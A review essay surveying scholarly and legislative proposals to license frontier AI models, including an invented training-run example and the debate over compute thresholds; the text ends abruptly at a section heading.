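# Licensing frontier AI models: the scholarly case for and against

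## What licensing a frontier AI model means and how the debate began

Frontier AI licensing is a proposed form of regulation under which developers would need a government's permission before training or releasing the most advanced AI models. Governments already license medicines, aircraft, banks and nuclear reactors in roughly this way. Since 2023, academics, think-tank researchers, company executives and legislators, most of them in the United States, have proposed doing the same for the most capable general-purpose AI. Other scholars soon replied that the largest companies would capture such a regime, that the state lacks the expertise to run it, or that nobody can yet verify the safety a license would certify. Both camps have used the word "license" for arrangements that place very different requirements on developers.

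### Frontier models, compute and evaluations

A frontier model is a general-purpose model at or near the highest level of capability of its time. Developers train it on a very large and varied body of text and other data, usually by having it predict the next word or word fragment. It can then translate, write software or answer legal questions, although developers did not build it specifically for any of these tasks. *AI Governance at the Frontier* (Narayanan, Ji and colleagues, 2025), a brief from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), uses the term similarly, for systems with capabilities "comparable to or slightly beyond the current cutting-edge."

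In *Frontier AI Regulation*, a white paper at the center of the licensing debate, Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues (2023) define frontier models as highly capable general-purpose models that could have capabilities sufficient to pose severe risks to public safety, such as enabling a non-expert to make a biological weapon or evading human control. The word "could" is important because many of the precautions they propose apply before anyone knows whether a given model has such capabilities. The definition excludes a narrow system for finding toxic molecules, however dangerous, which they would leave to more targeted law. They concede that their wording is too imprecise for a statute.

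A regulator cannot inspect a model that does not yet exist, so many proposals use training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. The unit is the floating-point operation, or FLOP, a single calculation on numbers with a decimal point. Ten thousand chips, each performing 10^15 operations a second without pause, would need about 116 days to finish a training run of 10^26 FLOP. Compute is only a rough guide to what a model can do, but a developer can estimate it before training begins.

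Developers and outside experts can run evaluations, which are tests of what a model can do or how it behaves, partway through training or once the model exists. Anderljung and colleagues want evaluations to test whether a model has dangerous capabilities and how reliably it does what its developer or user intends. In a typical test for a dangerous capability, the evaluator defines an undesirable behavior and then tries to elicit it through adversarial questioning and similar methods. In 2023 they judged these methods to be at an early stage. Evaluators mostly devised them case by case, and the results depended heavily on the evaluator's judgment.

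### How a license differs from registration, disclosure and auditing

Guha, Lawrence and colleagues (2024) define a licensing regime as one that authorizes people or organizations to do something the law otherwise prohibits. Their George Washington Law Review article, *AI Regulation Has Its Own Alignment Problem*, compares disclosure, registration, licensing and auditing as ways to regulate AI.

That definition alone does not quite separate a license from a registration. Under the US Foreign Agents Registration Act, a person who willfully acts for a foreign principal without registering faces up to five years in prison, and proposals for AI registration largely agree that the law should ban the use of unregistered models. The two differ in how much the government does before the activity may begin. A registrant files documents, usually pays a fee and keeps the information current. Guha and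 colleagues compare this to checking a box. The government learns who is doing what and can respond if something goes wrong. A license applicant must wait while officials review evidence and deliberate. For instance, a company that wants to sell a vaccine must send the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) its preclinical and clinical studies and draft labeling, and the agency may also inspect the manufacturer before deciding.

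Disclosure is a duty to give information to the public, customers or an agency, and it need not involve anyone's consent. In an audit, a reviewer examines a company or a model against stated criteria. The examination may be as thorough as a licensing review, but an audit does not by itself delay a release, because a separate rule has to attach consequences to the findings. Under a licensing regime, an applicant may have to register the model, disclose its test results and submit to an audit, and still may not proceed until the agency agrees.

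In practice, a single regime can register some products and in effect license others. In the United States, for example, every maker of medical devices must register with the FDA and list its products. Devices in the lowest risk class then reach the market under general rules, while riskier ones may need the agency's approval first.

A scheme's name is an even poorer guide to whether it is licensing or registration. American law speaks of pesticide "registration," yet the Environmental Protection Agency decides whether to approve a pesticide after analyzing in detail the costs and benefits of its use. Guha and colleagues cite this as a registration requirement that functions as a license. The opposite mismatch may exist in AI policy. In September 2023 Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley proposed a framework whose first item, in the text from Senator Blumenthal's office, is headed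 "Establish a Licensing Regime" but requires companies to "register" with an oversight body. The senators made licenses conditional on developers maintaining programs for risk management, pre-deployment testing, data governance and incident reporting. They did not specify whether the body could refuse a particular model that had performed badly in its tests, and without that power the regime would be closer to registration with conditions attached.

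### Three choices in every proposal

A licensing rule has to specify what is being licensed. Anderljung and colleagues observe in a footnote that a government could license either the activity or the entity. Licensing a model resembles drug approval, in which each new product is reviewed. Licensing a company resembles granting a bank charter, in which officials examine the organization and then let it operate under supervision. Guha and colleagues cite a 2023 bill by Senators Elizabeth Warren and Lindsey Graham as an example of company licensing. The bill would require "dominant" platforms, including those offering generative AI, to have a license to operate, and their top executives to certify compliance each year. Some organizations would go further and set professional standards or licenses for data scientists and machine-learning practitioners. Licensing each model gives more assurance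 about that model than licensing the company does, but it requires the agency to make a new decision at every release and to say when an updated model counts as a new one.

A deployment license permits a developer to release a model widely, while a development license permits it to train the model. Most proposals concern deployment, which is the more familiar arrangement. A drug company, for example, may develop a compound for years before asking permission to sell it. Anderljung and colleagues think that deployment licenses alone may be inadequate for models capable of large-scale harm. Thieves can steal a model before its release, and developers often use a model internally, or have paid testers try it, well before the public sees it. A developer might also never release a model and instead sell what the model helps to invent. Anderljung and colleagues admit that requiring permission this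 early is less common, but they point to two precedents. Experimental aircraft need a special certificate before anyone may test them, and a federal program controls who may possess certain dangerous pathogens and toxins.

A license requirement can apply to any sufficiently powerful model, whatever people do with it, or to AI of any power used in sensitive settings such as policing or medicine. Anderljung and colleagues take the first approach and would reserve licensing for the highest-risk activities, where other regulation appears inadequate. Blumenthal and Hawley proposed licensing both "sophisticated general-purpose" models (they gave OpenAI's GPT-4 as an example) and models for high-risk situations such as facial recognition. This would reach many more developers, including some whose systems are far from the frontier.

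### From an "FDA for algorithms" to the Senate

The idea predates the current generation of AI. In *An FDA for Algorithms* (2017), Andrew Tutt argued that criminal law and tort law, the law of compensation for harm, would not be enough to deal with machine-learning systems whose failures even their makers could not explain. He cited IBM's Watson, which beat two Jeopardy! champions but answered "Toronto" in a category on US cities. Tutt, then a lawyer in the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel writing in a personal capacity, proposed a federal agency that would approve certain classes of complex and dangerous algorithms before sale. Approval would require proof that the algorithms were safe and effective for their intended use and that adequate measures against misuse were in place. This was the most forceful power he considered for the agency, which could also set standards and require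 disclosure. Tutt acknowledged a debt to the law professor Ryan Calo, who had proposed a Federal Robotics Commission in 2014, but argued for regulating algorithms rather than robots.

Tutt's test depends on an algorithm having an intended use, a reasonable assumption for a self-driving car but much less so for a general-purpose model. The early dispute, however, was about institutions. As late as August 2022, O'Brien argued in *Do We Need a New Digital Regulatory Agency in the U.S.?* that the country did not need one, because the existing agencies needed greater technical literacy and adding another would not supply it.

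In the spring of 2023 the debate turned to the most powerful models. On April 19, a Senate subcommittee on cybersecurity asked Jason Matheny, president of the nonprofit research organization RAND and a former White House and intelligence official, what Congress should do differently from its handling of the early internet. "I think we need a licensing regime," he replied, according to the transcript from the Senate Armed Services Committee, and he spoke of controls on the models, the compute behind them and open release. In his milder prepared testimony for the same hearing, *Artificial Intelligence*, Matheny (2023) asked for licenses only in connection with exports of advanced chips. He wanted companies to report to the government on large training runs and trained models, which is registration or disclosure in the terms above.

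Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, made the proposal famous on May 16, when he urged a Senate Judiciary subcommittee to create an agency that would license AI efforts above a certain scale of capabilities. Blumenthal, who chaired the hearing, told reporters that Altman was "night and day compared to other CEOs." Understanding AI, the newsletter that recorded the remark, judged the plan not ready for use in *Congress shouldn't rush into regulating AI*. Also in May, Microsoft published a blueprint that called for licensing both large models and the data centers that host them. CSET later recalled that its executive director told a House committee in June that the country might need a new body "to license AI software."

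Two leading AI companies were asking for licenses, and this affected the debate from then on. Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, computer scientists at Princeton, rejected the idea in June 2023 in *Licensing is neither feasible nor effective for addressing AI risks*, an essay in the newsletter now called AI as Normal Technology. They argued that governments could not enforce licenses and that licensing would make the market more concentrated. The free-market think tank R Street also objected, in an essay titled *The Problem with AI Licensing & an "FDA for Algorithms"*, which linked the new proposals to Tutt's earlier phrase.

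The white paper by Anderljung and colleagues followed in July, with 24 authors. Four of them listed OpenAI as an affiliation, two Google DeepMind and one Microsoft. Another worked at Cohere For AI, the research lab of the model developer Cohere, and a Harvard author did the work while a contractor for OpenAI. Three of the six lead authors were at OpenAI or Google DeepMind. Most of the others on the list came from universities, think tanks and a law firm, and according to a note on the first page, authorship does not imply endorsement of every claim. Other scholars have classified the paper differently. Guha and colleagues attribute its licensing proposals to "OpenAI researchers," while Narayanan and colleagues at CSET chose it to represent academia among five proposals from different sectors.

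Anderljung, Schuett and Trager, all of the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research organization, wrote in their summary of the paper that company co-authors naturally raise a concern about bias, and they called the suspicion "healthy." They also listed as open questions whether a licensing regime was warranted or feasible at the time, which shows how tentative the case for licensing was at this stage.

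Guha and colleagues were mostly at Stanford, and none listed an AI company as an affiliation. The two groups of scholars are connected, however. Gillian Hadfield, who listed both the University of Toronto and OpenAI as affiliations on the white paper, also called for a national registry of large models in July 2023. She made that call with Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, the president of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, who then became a co-author of the Guha article.

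Blumenthal and Hawley announced their framework on September 8, 2023. According to Inside Privacy (2023), Blumenthal called it the first "tough, comprehensive legislative blueprint" for AI protections. Some supporters of strong rules came from outside industry. At a hearing before the two senators' subcommittee, Tech Policy Press reported, one witness asked for an independent agency and licenses for advanced models, and the law professor Woodrow Hartzog warned that transparency rules, ethical principles and mitigating bias were "vital but only half measures."

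Altman's enthusiasm for licensing did not last. When he returned to the Senate in May 2025, he asked for "sensible regulation" that "does not slow us down," according to Fortune (2025). In September 2025, however, the two senators introduced a bill that would require federal evaluation of models trained with more than 10^26 FLOP and fine a developer $1 million for every day that a model operated without clearance (Nextgov, *Senators propose federal approval framework for advanced AI systems going to market*, 2025).

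## How the proposed licensing procedures would work

### Why permission would come before release

Governments usually enforce safety rules by punishing the companies that break them. For frontier AI, Anderljung and colleagues describe a supervisory authority that could demand information, inspect sites, name violators publicly, fine them and, in an extreme case, shut a company out of the market. Their example is a developer that repeatedly releases models useful to cybercriminals, contributes to billions of dollars in damage and ignores the regulator's explicit instructions. The damage would already be done by then, and they offer licensing as a more preventive approach.

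Proponents of licensing argue for prevention because they think frontier models pose unusual problems: dangerous capabilities can appear unexpectedly, developers cannot reliably stop people from misusing a released model, and models spread quickly. A fine won't deter a developer that doesn't know its model is dangerous, and it can't retrieve a model that thousands of people have already copied.

The law professors Malgieri and Pasquale (2023) reach the same conclusion from more ordinary harms. In *Licensing high-risk artificial intelligence*, they argue that companies treat small fines as a cost of doing business and that litigation takes years to set a precedent. They add that a late ban can hurt the people it is meant to protect. In 2023 the Italian data protection authority blocked the companion chatbot Replika and then ChatGPT, and many users who had come to rely on them suffered distress.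 Malgieri and Pasquale think the authority was right to act, but users would have been harmed whether it acted or not. If it could have refused permission before release, nobody would yet have depended on the product.

Anderljung and colleagues outline two possible licenses. To get a deployment license, a developer would have to show that it met specified safety standards, and it would have to keep meeting them to keep the license. The standards they suggest include assessing the model's dangerous capabilities and controllability, having outside experts scrutinize it, and monitoring it after release. A fixed protocol would determine how the model could be released based on its assessed risk, ranging from release without restrictions to no release. A development license would have to be based on the developer's conduct, since the model would not exist yet. The developer might have to protect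 its models against theft, keep a register of risks and safety incidents, and assess the risks of each new training run before starting it. The government could subsidize smaller organizations' compliance costs.

They would reserve licensing for the highest-risk activities, so they did not urge it for the models of 2023, where it could have burdened developers out of proportion to the risk. They also warned that hasty rules could lock in immature methods, so they put investment in standards and evaluations first. They present licensing as a power for later use and spend about a page of their paper on how it would operate.

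### Drugs and aircraft as templates

*Certified Safe* (2024) proposes a much fuller procedure for frontier AI, called "approval regulation." Under this approach, a company may not sell a product, or in some industries even develop it, until a regulator approves it based on tests of that product. The report draws on two American agencies that work this way, the FDA and the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA).

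Drug approval grew out of a 1937 disaster in which more than 100 people died after taking a liquid form of the drug sulfanilamide. The liquid, which the S.E. Massengill company had tested for flavor, appearance and fragrance before selling it, contained a poison used as antifreeze. In 1938 Congress required companies to submit evidence that a new drug was safe before selling it, but gave the FDA only 60 days to reject an application. A 1962 law extended this to 180 days and required clinical trials for safety and effectiveness.

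The FAA's counterpart is type certification, its process for approving new airplane designs. A manufacturer consults the agency about its design, applies, and agrees with it on a series of tests. The manufacturer then runs the tests on prototypes, on the ground and in flight. The agency checks the results and has its own pilots fly the airplane before it allows production and sale.

*Certified Safe* bases its procedure mainly on aircraft certification because aircraft and frontier models are developed in a similar order. Engineers design the product, spend months and a great deal of money building something they can test, test it, release it and then monitor it. A regulator can place a gate between phases, where the project waits until officials approve a document or an action. The five phases are ideation, before training, training, compliance showing and finding, and post-deployment. The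 report uses an imaginary Federal AI Administration as its example regulator, although an existing department could also do the work.

### From first plans to permission to train

The developer of Larch, a language model invented as an example, plans to train it with 3 x 10^26 FLOP. On 100,000 chips, each sustaining 4 x 10^14 operations a second, the run would take about 87 days.

During ideation, the developer and the agency informally discuss the design, which features the developer could later show to be safe, and a timetable. The phase ends when the developer reports how much compute it intends to use. Projects below 10^26 FLOP normally leave the process here, although the agency may keep one that falls just short or has an unusual design. Larch is at three times the threshold, so it continues in the process.

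The agency then decides whether the project needs a certification board, as most projects of this size would. The board consists of independent machine-learning experts and the agency's senior inspectors and officials. It decides how closely to be involved based on the developer's experience, the novelty of the design and the target release date. The board can approve or reject the developer's materials at each gate from here to the final certificate.

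To pass the next gate, the developer submits a Training Authorization Application, which has five parts. The first is a full specification of the model, including its architecture, training data and expected deployment setting. Larch's developer writes that it will offer the model to the public through a website and to other companies through a programming interface, and that those companies will be able to fine-tune it (train it further on their own data). The second is a timeline, which gives the exact number of operations and the order of the training stages.

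The third part of the application, which is the most original, must predict how well the model will perform at various checkpoints, the intermediate versions that developers routinely save and can test. Each prediction must include a tolerance range and the data and reasoning behind it. Developers can make these predictions because they know from experience roughly how performance improves with compute, a regularity they call a scaling law. The agency will probably reject the application if it is not satisfied that the reasoning is sound. *Certified Safe* acknowledges in a note that scaling laws predict a model's general performance, and that the techniques for converting this into predictions of particular abilities may miss an ability that emerges suddenly.

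Suppose one of the predictions for Larch concerns a hacking test on which the best existing model scores 60 percent. The developer expects Larch to score 40 percent (range 34 to 46) halfway through training and 58 percent (range 50 to 66) at the end.

These predictions determine the last two parts of the application. One sets out safety measures during training, such as cheap tests run very often and a full set of tests at longer intervals. The measures must be in place when training starts and must include a buffer in case the model becomes somewhat more capable than expected. The other part covers security. The agency would certify data centers according to the attackers they could withstand, from moderately skilled thieves up to the cyber forces of a state, and would set similar requirements for any other place that stored the model. Nobody expects Larch to surpass existing models by much,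 so suppose the board accepts a data center that can keep out organized criminals but probably not a foreign intelligence service.

The agency checks the five parts, using broad powers to inspect sites and request information, then issues a Training Authorization. The developer notifies the agency and begins training.

### A training run that overshoots its predictions

During training, agency staff visit to verify that the developer is using the promised safety and security measures and that the run's scale and data match the authorization. The developer tests each checkpoint and must try to bring out its best performance, for instance by fine-tuning it first, because an unrefined model can look weaker than it is. The invented results for Larch are as follows.

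| Day | Compute used (FLOP) | Predicted score and range | Measured score | Prediction as revised on day 43 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 22 | 0.75 x 10^26 | 25% (20–30) | 28% | |
| 43 | 1.5 x 10^26 | 40% (34–46) | 61% | |
| 65 | 2.25 x 10^26 | 50% (43–57) | | 78% (72–84) |
| 87 | 3 x 10^26 | 58% (50–66) | | 88% (82–94) |

If a result falls outside the predicted range, the developer must revise its later predictions. It does not have to explain why the model did so well, since it may not know. It can regain the agency's confidence if its revised predictions come true, or argue that the new abilities are harmless. If the revised predictions are much higher, as they are here, the safety and security requirements become stricter.

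The board may also pause the run in either of two situations. One is an extreme overshoot, such as the report's example of a model that matches the state of the art a third of the way through training and still has substantial improvement ahead. The other is when the board concludes that it would probably have refused authorization had it seen the new predictions at the start. Larch meets both conditions. Halfway through training, it already beats every existing model at hacking, and the board would not have let a model with a forecast of 88 percent train in a building that a foreign government could probably break into. The board pauses the run, and training resumes six weeks later, after the developer has moved the work to a more secure data center. Larch scores 80 percent at the next checkpoint, inside the revised range, and 87 percent at the end.

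The proposal relies on pauses being expensive. If each chip rents for $2 an hour, 100,000 of them cost $4.8 million a day, so a six-week pause would cost Larch's developer about $200 million unless it found other work for the chips. A developer has reason to predict accurately because it risks such a delay if it predicts too little and has to pay for unnecessary security if it predicts too much.

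The incentive weakens if the developer can give a wide range. If Larch's application had predicted 30 to 65 percent at the halfway point, the score of 61 would have triggered nothing. *Certified Safe* would allow wide ranges for particularly novel models, which are the most likely to surprise everyone. The agency could refuse a range that looked too wide, but it would need to know enough about scaling to argue with the developer. There is also no numerical trigger for a pause, so the board would use its own discretion in a decision worth hundreds of millions of dollars.

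A pause also doesn't protect the copy of Larch already saved in the less secure data center, which by day 43 is the best hacking model in the world. The report cites RAND research suggesting that even large investments in security might not keep out the most capable states. Approval before training can make theft harder, but how well it protects a model depends on the accuracy of the predictions used to set the security level.

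### Planning the tests and making the case for release

The agency and the developer plan the final tests during the months of training, which is meant to save time. Aircraft manufacturers and the FAA settle their test plans earlier, before testing begins.

The agency and the developer write two documents. The certification basis, mainly the agency's responsibility, lists every requirement the model must meet before release. The certification plan, mainly the developer's responsibility, sets out the tests that will show whether the model meets them. In aviation, the requirements can be very exact. For part of the takeoff path, a twin-engine airplane must be able to climb at a gradient of at least 1.2 percent, and emergency lights must stay bright enough for at least ten minutes after an emergency landing. When a design has unusual features, the FAA adds special conditions. It added 32 for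 the Airbus A380, the world's largest passenger aircraft.

A model's certification basis would work in the same way. It would start from general federal requirements that depended on how the developer meant to deploy the model, so a model for a company's own staff might face fewer requirements about bias than a public one. The agency would then add special conditions based on what the evaluators learned during the model's training. If they found that a model would soon be able to navigate the internet by itself, for example, the agency might require it to obey the files that list which pages of a website automated visitors should avoid. Larch's hacking score leads to a special condition that the model must not give an amateur substantial help in breaking into a company's network. *Certified Safe* calls for each requirement to be specific and testable, and for the whole list to be complete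 enough to establish safety by itself. Whether anyone can write such a list for a general-purpose model is much disputed.

After training, the developer runs the planned experiments. Some requirements need only a score on a standard test. Others, like Larch's special condition, are too abstract for that and need a structured argument of the kind engineers already use for submarines and railways. The developer breaks the claim that the requirement is met into smaller claims and supports each with evidence. For Larch, the developer might try to show that the model refuses direct requests for help with an attack, that known tricks for getting around the refusals fail, and that the developer's monitoring catches customers who keep trying.

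Agency staff then check the developer's claims by watching some of the experiments and repeating a representative sample of the others, preferably without telling the developer which ones. They have full access to the model's internals and can run their own private tests. If a requirement remains unproven, the board may ask for more evidence. If the board concludes that the model cannot meet the requirement, the developer can ask for a narrower release or alter the model, which requires repeating a large sample of the tests.

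Suppose the testers find that a customer could remove Larch's refusals by fine-tuning it. The developer drops the fine-tuning service and keeps the website and the ordinary programming interface. The board approves this version and issues a model deployment card, which lists the conditions under which the developer may deploy Larch. Any other deployment is illegal. The card can also require outside monitoring, emergency shutdown procedures and security rules for the sites that run the model.

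A second document, the instructions for continued safety, governs the period after release. The developer and the agency periodically retest the model with the latest techniques for drawing out its abilities. The developer reports harmful incidents and near misses. It also tells the agency before fine-tuning the model to fix a safety problem, but can usually keep the model running in the meantime. The certificate doesn't need regular renewal, but inspectors may recommend a fine, a suspension or a revocation. The FAA used a comparable power in early 2024, when it grounded Boeing's 737-9 MAX until the aircraft passed inspection.

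Under the schematic, the developer and the agency negotiate a timetable at the beginning. A developer that misses a date may have to wait longer for its certificate, but the board has no fixed time limit for its own decisions. The history of the FDA suggests that such limits matter a great deal. A short limit can force officials to decide before they understand the product, and without one they can hold up a release indefinitely by doing nothing.

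### Other places to put the gate

Other proposals would require less permission, or require it for different things. *Safe before sale* (2023), by Merlin Stein and Connor Dunlop for the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research institute, adapts the model used for drugs and medical devices. Malgieri and Pasquale would license particular high-risk systems. Americans for Responsible Innovation, an American advocacy group, listed six minimum conditions for a federal law in *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance*. It turned them into a detailed plan in *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier* (August 2026), which would replace the application with continuous supervision.

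| Proposal | Who must apply | When | What they must show | Who can refuse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anderljung and colleagues | Developers of the highest-risk frontier models | Before wide release, and possibly before training | Compliance with safety standards; for training, security and sound risk practices | A government authority, not yet chosen |
| *Certified Safe* | Developers planning to use more than 10^26 FLOP | Before training and again before release | Credible predictions and adequate security, then every item in the certification basis | The agency, through a certification board |
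| Ada Lovelace Institute | Developers of foundation models, and providers of some high-risk applications | Before marketing, with notice of large training runs | Evidence of safety, including third-party audits | An AI regulator for models; sector agencies for uses |
| Malgieri and Pasquale | Providers of high-risk AI systems | Before commercial use | Security, non-discrimination, accuracy, appropriateness and correctability | A public licensing agency |
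| Americans for Responsible Innovation | Nobody; the largest developers file safety frameworks | Continuously | That the framework meets federal standards and that they follow it | Senior officials can order a halt, but a court must extend it |

Stein and Dunlop interviewed 20 experts and studied how the FDA handles its riskiest class of medical devices, especially software. They illustrate the process with an imaginary program that guides a robotic arm to a vein to take blood. Before testing it on patients, the developer sends the FDA its research design, and the two agree on what the trial has to prove. In the example, the program must be 98 percent accurate in a trial at 15 facilities with 50 patients each. The FDA reviews the results and then monitors the program in use. It can also approve a plan for future changes in advance, so the developer can make them without applying again. A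 new use still requires a new approval.

The agreement about what to prove is the hardest feature to transfer to general-purpose models. A program for finding veins has one job, and data from 750 patients can show how well it does that job. The Ada Lovelace Institute paper concedes that the FDA judges products in narrow contexts and may be poorly equipped for a general-purpose model's unexpected capabilities or for risks that spread through the whole economy. It therefore proposes adding a second stage of approval. A regulator would approve the underlying model (a "foundation model," in the paper's terms) before it went on the market. In high-risk fields, the existing agency for that field would also approve each use. A hospital product built on Larch would need two approvals, one for Larch and one for the product.

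The AI Now Institute, in *What can we learn from the FDA model for AI regulation*, is more skeptical of the first of those gates. It finds the FDA's approach translates best to finished applications, where an evaluator can check whether a product is safe and effective. For underlying models, it thinks identifying all the possible harms in advance may be impossible, and it suggests looking to how financial regulators treat systemic risk.

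The proposals also differ over training. Stein and Dunlop say that a gate works best once a risk is identifiable and before it can spread, and they consider market entry the most obvious place for it. For a large training run, a developer would only have to notify the regulator and share information. Larch's overshoot on day 43 would appear in the developer's documentation, but the regulator would have no gate at which to stop the run. A gate at market entry is reasonable if the danger comes mainly from millions of users, but it is too late if the danger comes from theft or from the developer's own use of the model. Anderljung and colleagues consider a development license for this reason.

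The Ada Lovelace Institute proposal spreads responsibility for models on the market more widely than an aircraft-style certificate does. Developers, companies that build on their models and hosting services such as GitHub would all have to restrict, suspend or retire a model that proved harmful. Users would have an easy way to report serious risks, and an ombudsman might record complaints.

Malgieri and Pasquale focus on uses of AI where an error or bias can damage someone's life, such as hiring, policing, education and access to public benefits. Under their proposal, such a system is unlawful until its provider justifies it in a statement to a public authority, which decides whether to permit its sale. The table lists the five things the provider must establish. For example, an employer's screening tool built on Larch would have to produce accurate results without discriminating, and rejected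 candidates would need some way to get mistakes corrected. The provider would also have to show that the tool uses only data relevant to the job, which would exclude an applicant's religion or plans for parental leave.

Malgieri and Pasquale borrow the reversed burden of proof from the European Union's data protection law, which makes organizations responsible for showing that they comply. But that law does not require official permission before risky processing begins. The EU's AI Act, still a draft when they wrote, did require an assessment before high-risk systems were sold. They found its list of such systems too rigid and objected that providers would not have to publish their justification. They want at least a summary made public so that people outside the agency can challenge it.

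Their proposal is less settled on scope. They adopt the draft Act's definition of high risk but criticize the Act for going no further, and in one comparison they extend the duty of justification to any AI system. They acknowledge that this would be hard to administer and suggest starting with the most troubling practices of the largest companies, perhaps with systems that affect more than a million people. Audits and periodic renewals would catch providers that broke their promises after receiving a license. The procedure would do little about Larch itself, because a provider could justify a hiring tool as fair and accurate without anyone asking how well the underlying model can hack.

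### Supervision without an application

The six conditions from Americans for Responsible Innovation come close to licensing. Developers may not write the safety standards alone, and the government must make the standards mandatory and enforce them. A model must "pass" an evaluation before public release, with safeguards against any dangerous capability that testers find. An independent party must verify compliance, and the government must fill this role until a private market for such checks develops. Federal law may override state law only narrowly. Finally, there must be a fair and clearly defined procedure for prohibiting, restricting or pausing a release. The group wanted this partly because the Trump administration had effectively restricted some new models in June 2026 without such a procedure, which the group called a de facto licensing scheme.

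Under the August blueprint, however, each large developer publishes a safety framework instead of applying for a certificate. The framework covers five areas of risk: biological, nuclear and similar weapons, hacking, the automation of AI research, large-scale manipulation, and loss of control. For each, it explains how the developer tests for the danger, what result obliges the developer to act, and when it will notify the authorities. A regulator sets minimum standards for these frameworks and revises them periodically, but may not let the level of safety fall. Examiners check both whether the framework is good enough and whether the developer follows it. This approach follows the example of banking, where the Federal Reserve keeps standing teams to supervise the largest institutions.

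Larch's developer would not need permission to train it. The score of 61 percent on day 43 would probably cross a threshold in the developer's framework, and the developer would then have to take whatever steps it had promised there. This would apply even if it never sold Larch, because Americans for Responsible Innovation counts internal use as deployment. If the overshoot reflected a material advance in automating its own research, the developer would also have to report that within four business days.

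To stop Larch over the developer's objection, officials would have to use an emergency power. Named senior officials could halt its training, internal use or release, or recall it after release. The order would take effect immediately but lapse after 72 hours unless the government asked a court to extend it. If it did, the order would stay in force while the court considered the request, up to a fixed limit. The court would need substantial evidence of present or imminent severe harm to uphold the order.

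*Certified Safe* argues that a regulator that can force a recall in effect controls release too, since few companies would launch a product they expected to have to withdraw. By that argument, the blueprint's procedure would amount to a license. But the argument assumes that the regulator can order a recall on its own judgment. Under the blueprint, the government has to prove its case quickly, and the developer may go ahead if the court fails to rule in time. Under certification, the developer must prove its case, and a model on which the board has not ruled stays off the market. For a model like Larch, whose abilities surprised its developers, the evidence may well be inconclusive, and the two procedures would then give opposite results.

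One provision of the blueprint narrows that difference. If a safeguard's adequacy is disputed, Americans for Responsible Innovation would require development or deployment to stop until the dispute is resolved. The blueprint does not specify who may raise such a dispute or how long it may last. If an examiner could raise one simply by objecting, the developer would need the examiner's agreement before every contested release.

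## Which models or companies would need a license

Every licensing law needs a rule about who must apply. The proposed rules differ in which dangerous models they would exempt and which harmless ones they would cover. Larch's developer, for example, could normally have skipped the certification process in *Certified Safe* if it had found a way to train an equally good hacking model with less than 10^26 FLOP.

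### Why proposals count computation

*Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) gives the fullest defense of compute thresholds. Developers should be able to estimate training compute fairly accurately in advance, since a large run costs millions of dollars and companies plan it carefully. A company that rents out chips can confirm how much compute a developer used without seeing the model or its data. Cheating is also difficult because, with any given training method, less compute produces a weaker model.

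A high threshold also exempts small developers. Heim and Koessler estimated in 2024 that renting the chips for 10^26 operations would cost about $70 million, assuming an optimistic price and excluding staff and experiments.

Training compute is only loosely connected with danger. More compute makes a model better at its training task, which usually gives it greater abilities, and greater abilities usually bring greater risk. Heim and Koessler concede that none of these correlations is perfect and that compute is therefore a "very crude proxy for risk." Some abilities appear suddenly, and the harm a model does also depends on how many people want to misuse it and how well society can defend itself.

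The 10^26 threshold comes from Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed in October 2023. Companies had to notify the government about models above the threshold and share safety test results, but they did not need a license. For models trained mainly on biological sequence data, the threshold was 10^23. As of July 2024, no company had officially reported a model above the general threshold. President Trump rescinded the order in January 2025, but by then others had adopted the number, and the Senate bill of September 2025 also used it.

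Hooker (2024) objects in *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* that no government has justified choosing 10^26, or the European Union's 10^25, over any other number. Heim and Koessler do not derive the number, but they offer a rationale. A regulator that sets the threshold just above the largest existing models assumes that those models are safe enough and that the next ones might not be. Supporters of SB 1047, a California bill that the governor vetoed in September 2024, defended its 10^26 threshold in the same way, because they wanted to cover the generation after GPT-4. The threshold therefore reflected how much computation the largest models used in 2023 and 2024, and it provides little evidence of how much makes a model dangerous.

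### How better algorithms undermine a fixed threshold

Researchers keep finding ways to get the same abilities from less computation. A common example by 2024 was Gopher, a language model with 280 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training), which the French company Mistral roughly matched with a model of only 7 billion. Hooker attributes such gains to better data and training techniques, and gives more examples. Llama-3 8B easily outperforms Falcon 180B, which has more than 20 times as many parameters. Among models submitted to one public leaderboard over two years, a growing number of large ones scored below the best small one.

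These comparisons somewhat overstate the problem for a compute threshold. They are based on parameter counts, but compute also depends on the amount of training data, so a small model trained on a lot of text can use as much compute as a much larger one. They also compare the best small models with the weaker large ones.

In a 2023 essay for AI as Normal Technology, Kapoor and Narayanan reported that training an image classifier to the same level of performance became 44 times cheaper between 2012 and 2019. The cost therefore halved about every 15 months, and at that rate it would fall a hundredfold in about eight and a half years. If better algorithms accounted for the whole decline, a developer could by then achieve with 10^24 FLOP what had once taken 10^26.

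Language models appear to have improved faster than image classifiers. *Certified Safe* reported in 2024 that algorithmic progress since 2017 had been about as fast as the growth in training compute, which was more than fourfold a year. At fourfold a year, the computation needed for a given ability halves every six months and falls a hundredfold in 3.3 years. A model equal to Larch would then fall below the 10^26 threshold in less than ten months, compared with about two years at the image classifiers' rate.

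Chips also become cheaper, so more developers can afford to train a given model even though it needs the same number of operations. Heim and Koessler cite research showing that the amount of computation a dollar buys on machine learning chips doubles every 2.1 years. Combined with fourfold annual algorithmic progress, this would bring the abilities of a $70 million training run below $1 million in about two and a half years. Kapoor and Narayanan estimated that one of the most capable open models of mid-2023 had cost less than $1 million to train. They concluded that licensing would gain "a few years" at most before so many developers could afford a given capability that no one could police them. The arithmetic supports their conclusion if the historical rates continue.

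How serious this is depends on the license's purpose. A fixed threshold cannot permanently keep a dangerous ability away from unlicensed developers, but it may still help officials spot a new danger early. Transformer's *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril*, an essay defending such thresholds, points out that the leading language models have consistently been the ones trained with the most compute, so new dangers will probably appear first in the largest models. Under that argument, a threshold is successful if it gives officials early warning, even if smaller models acquire the same ability later.

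### Computation after training

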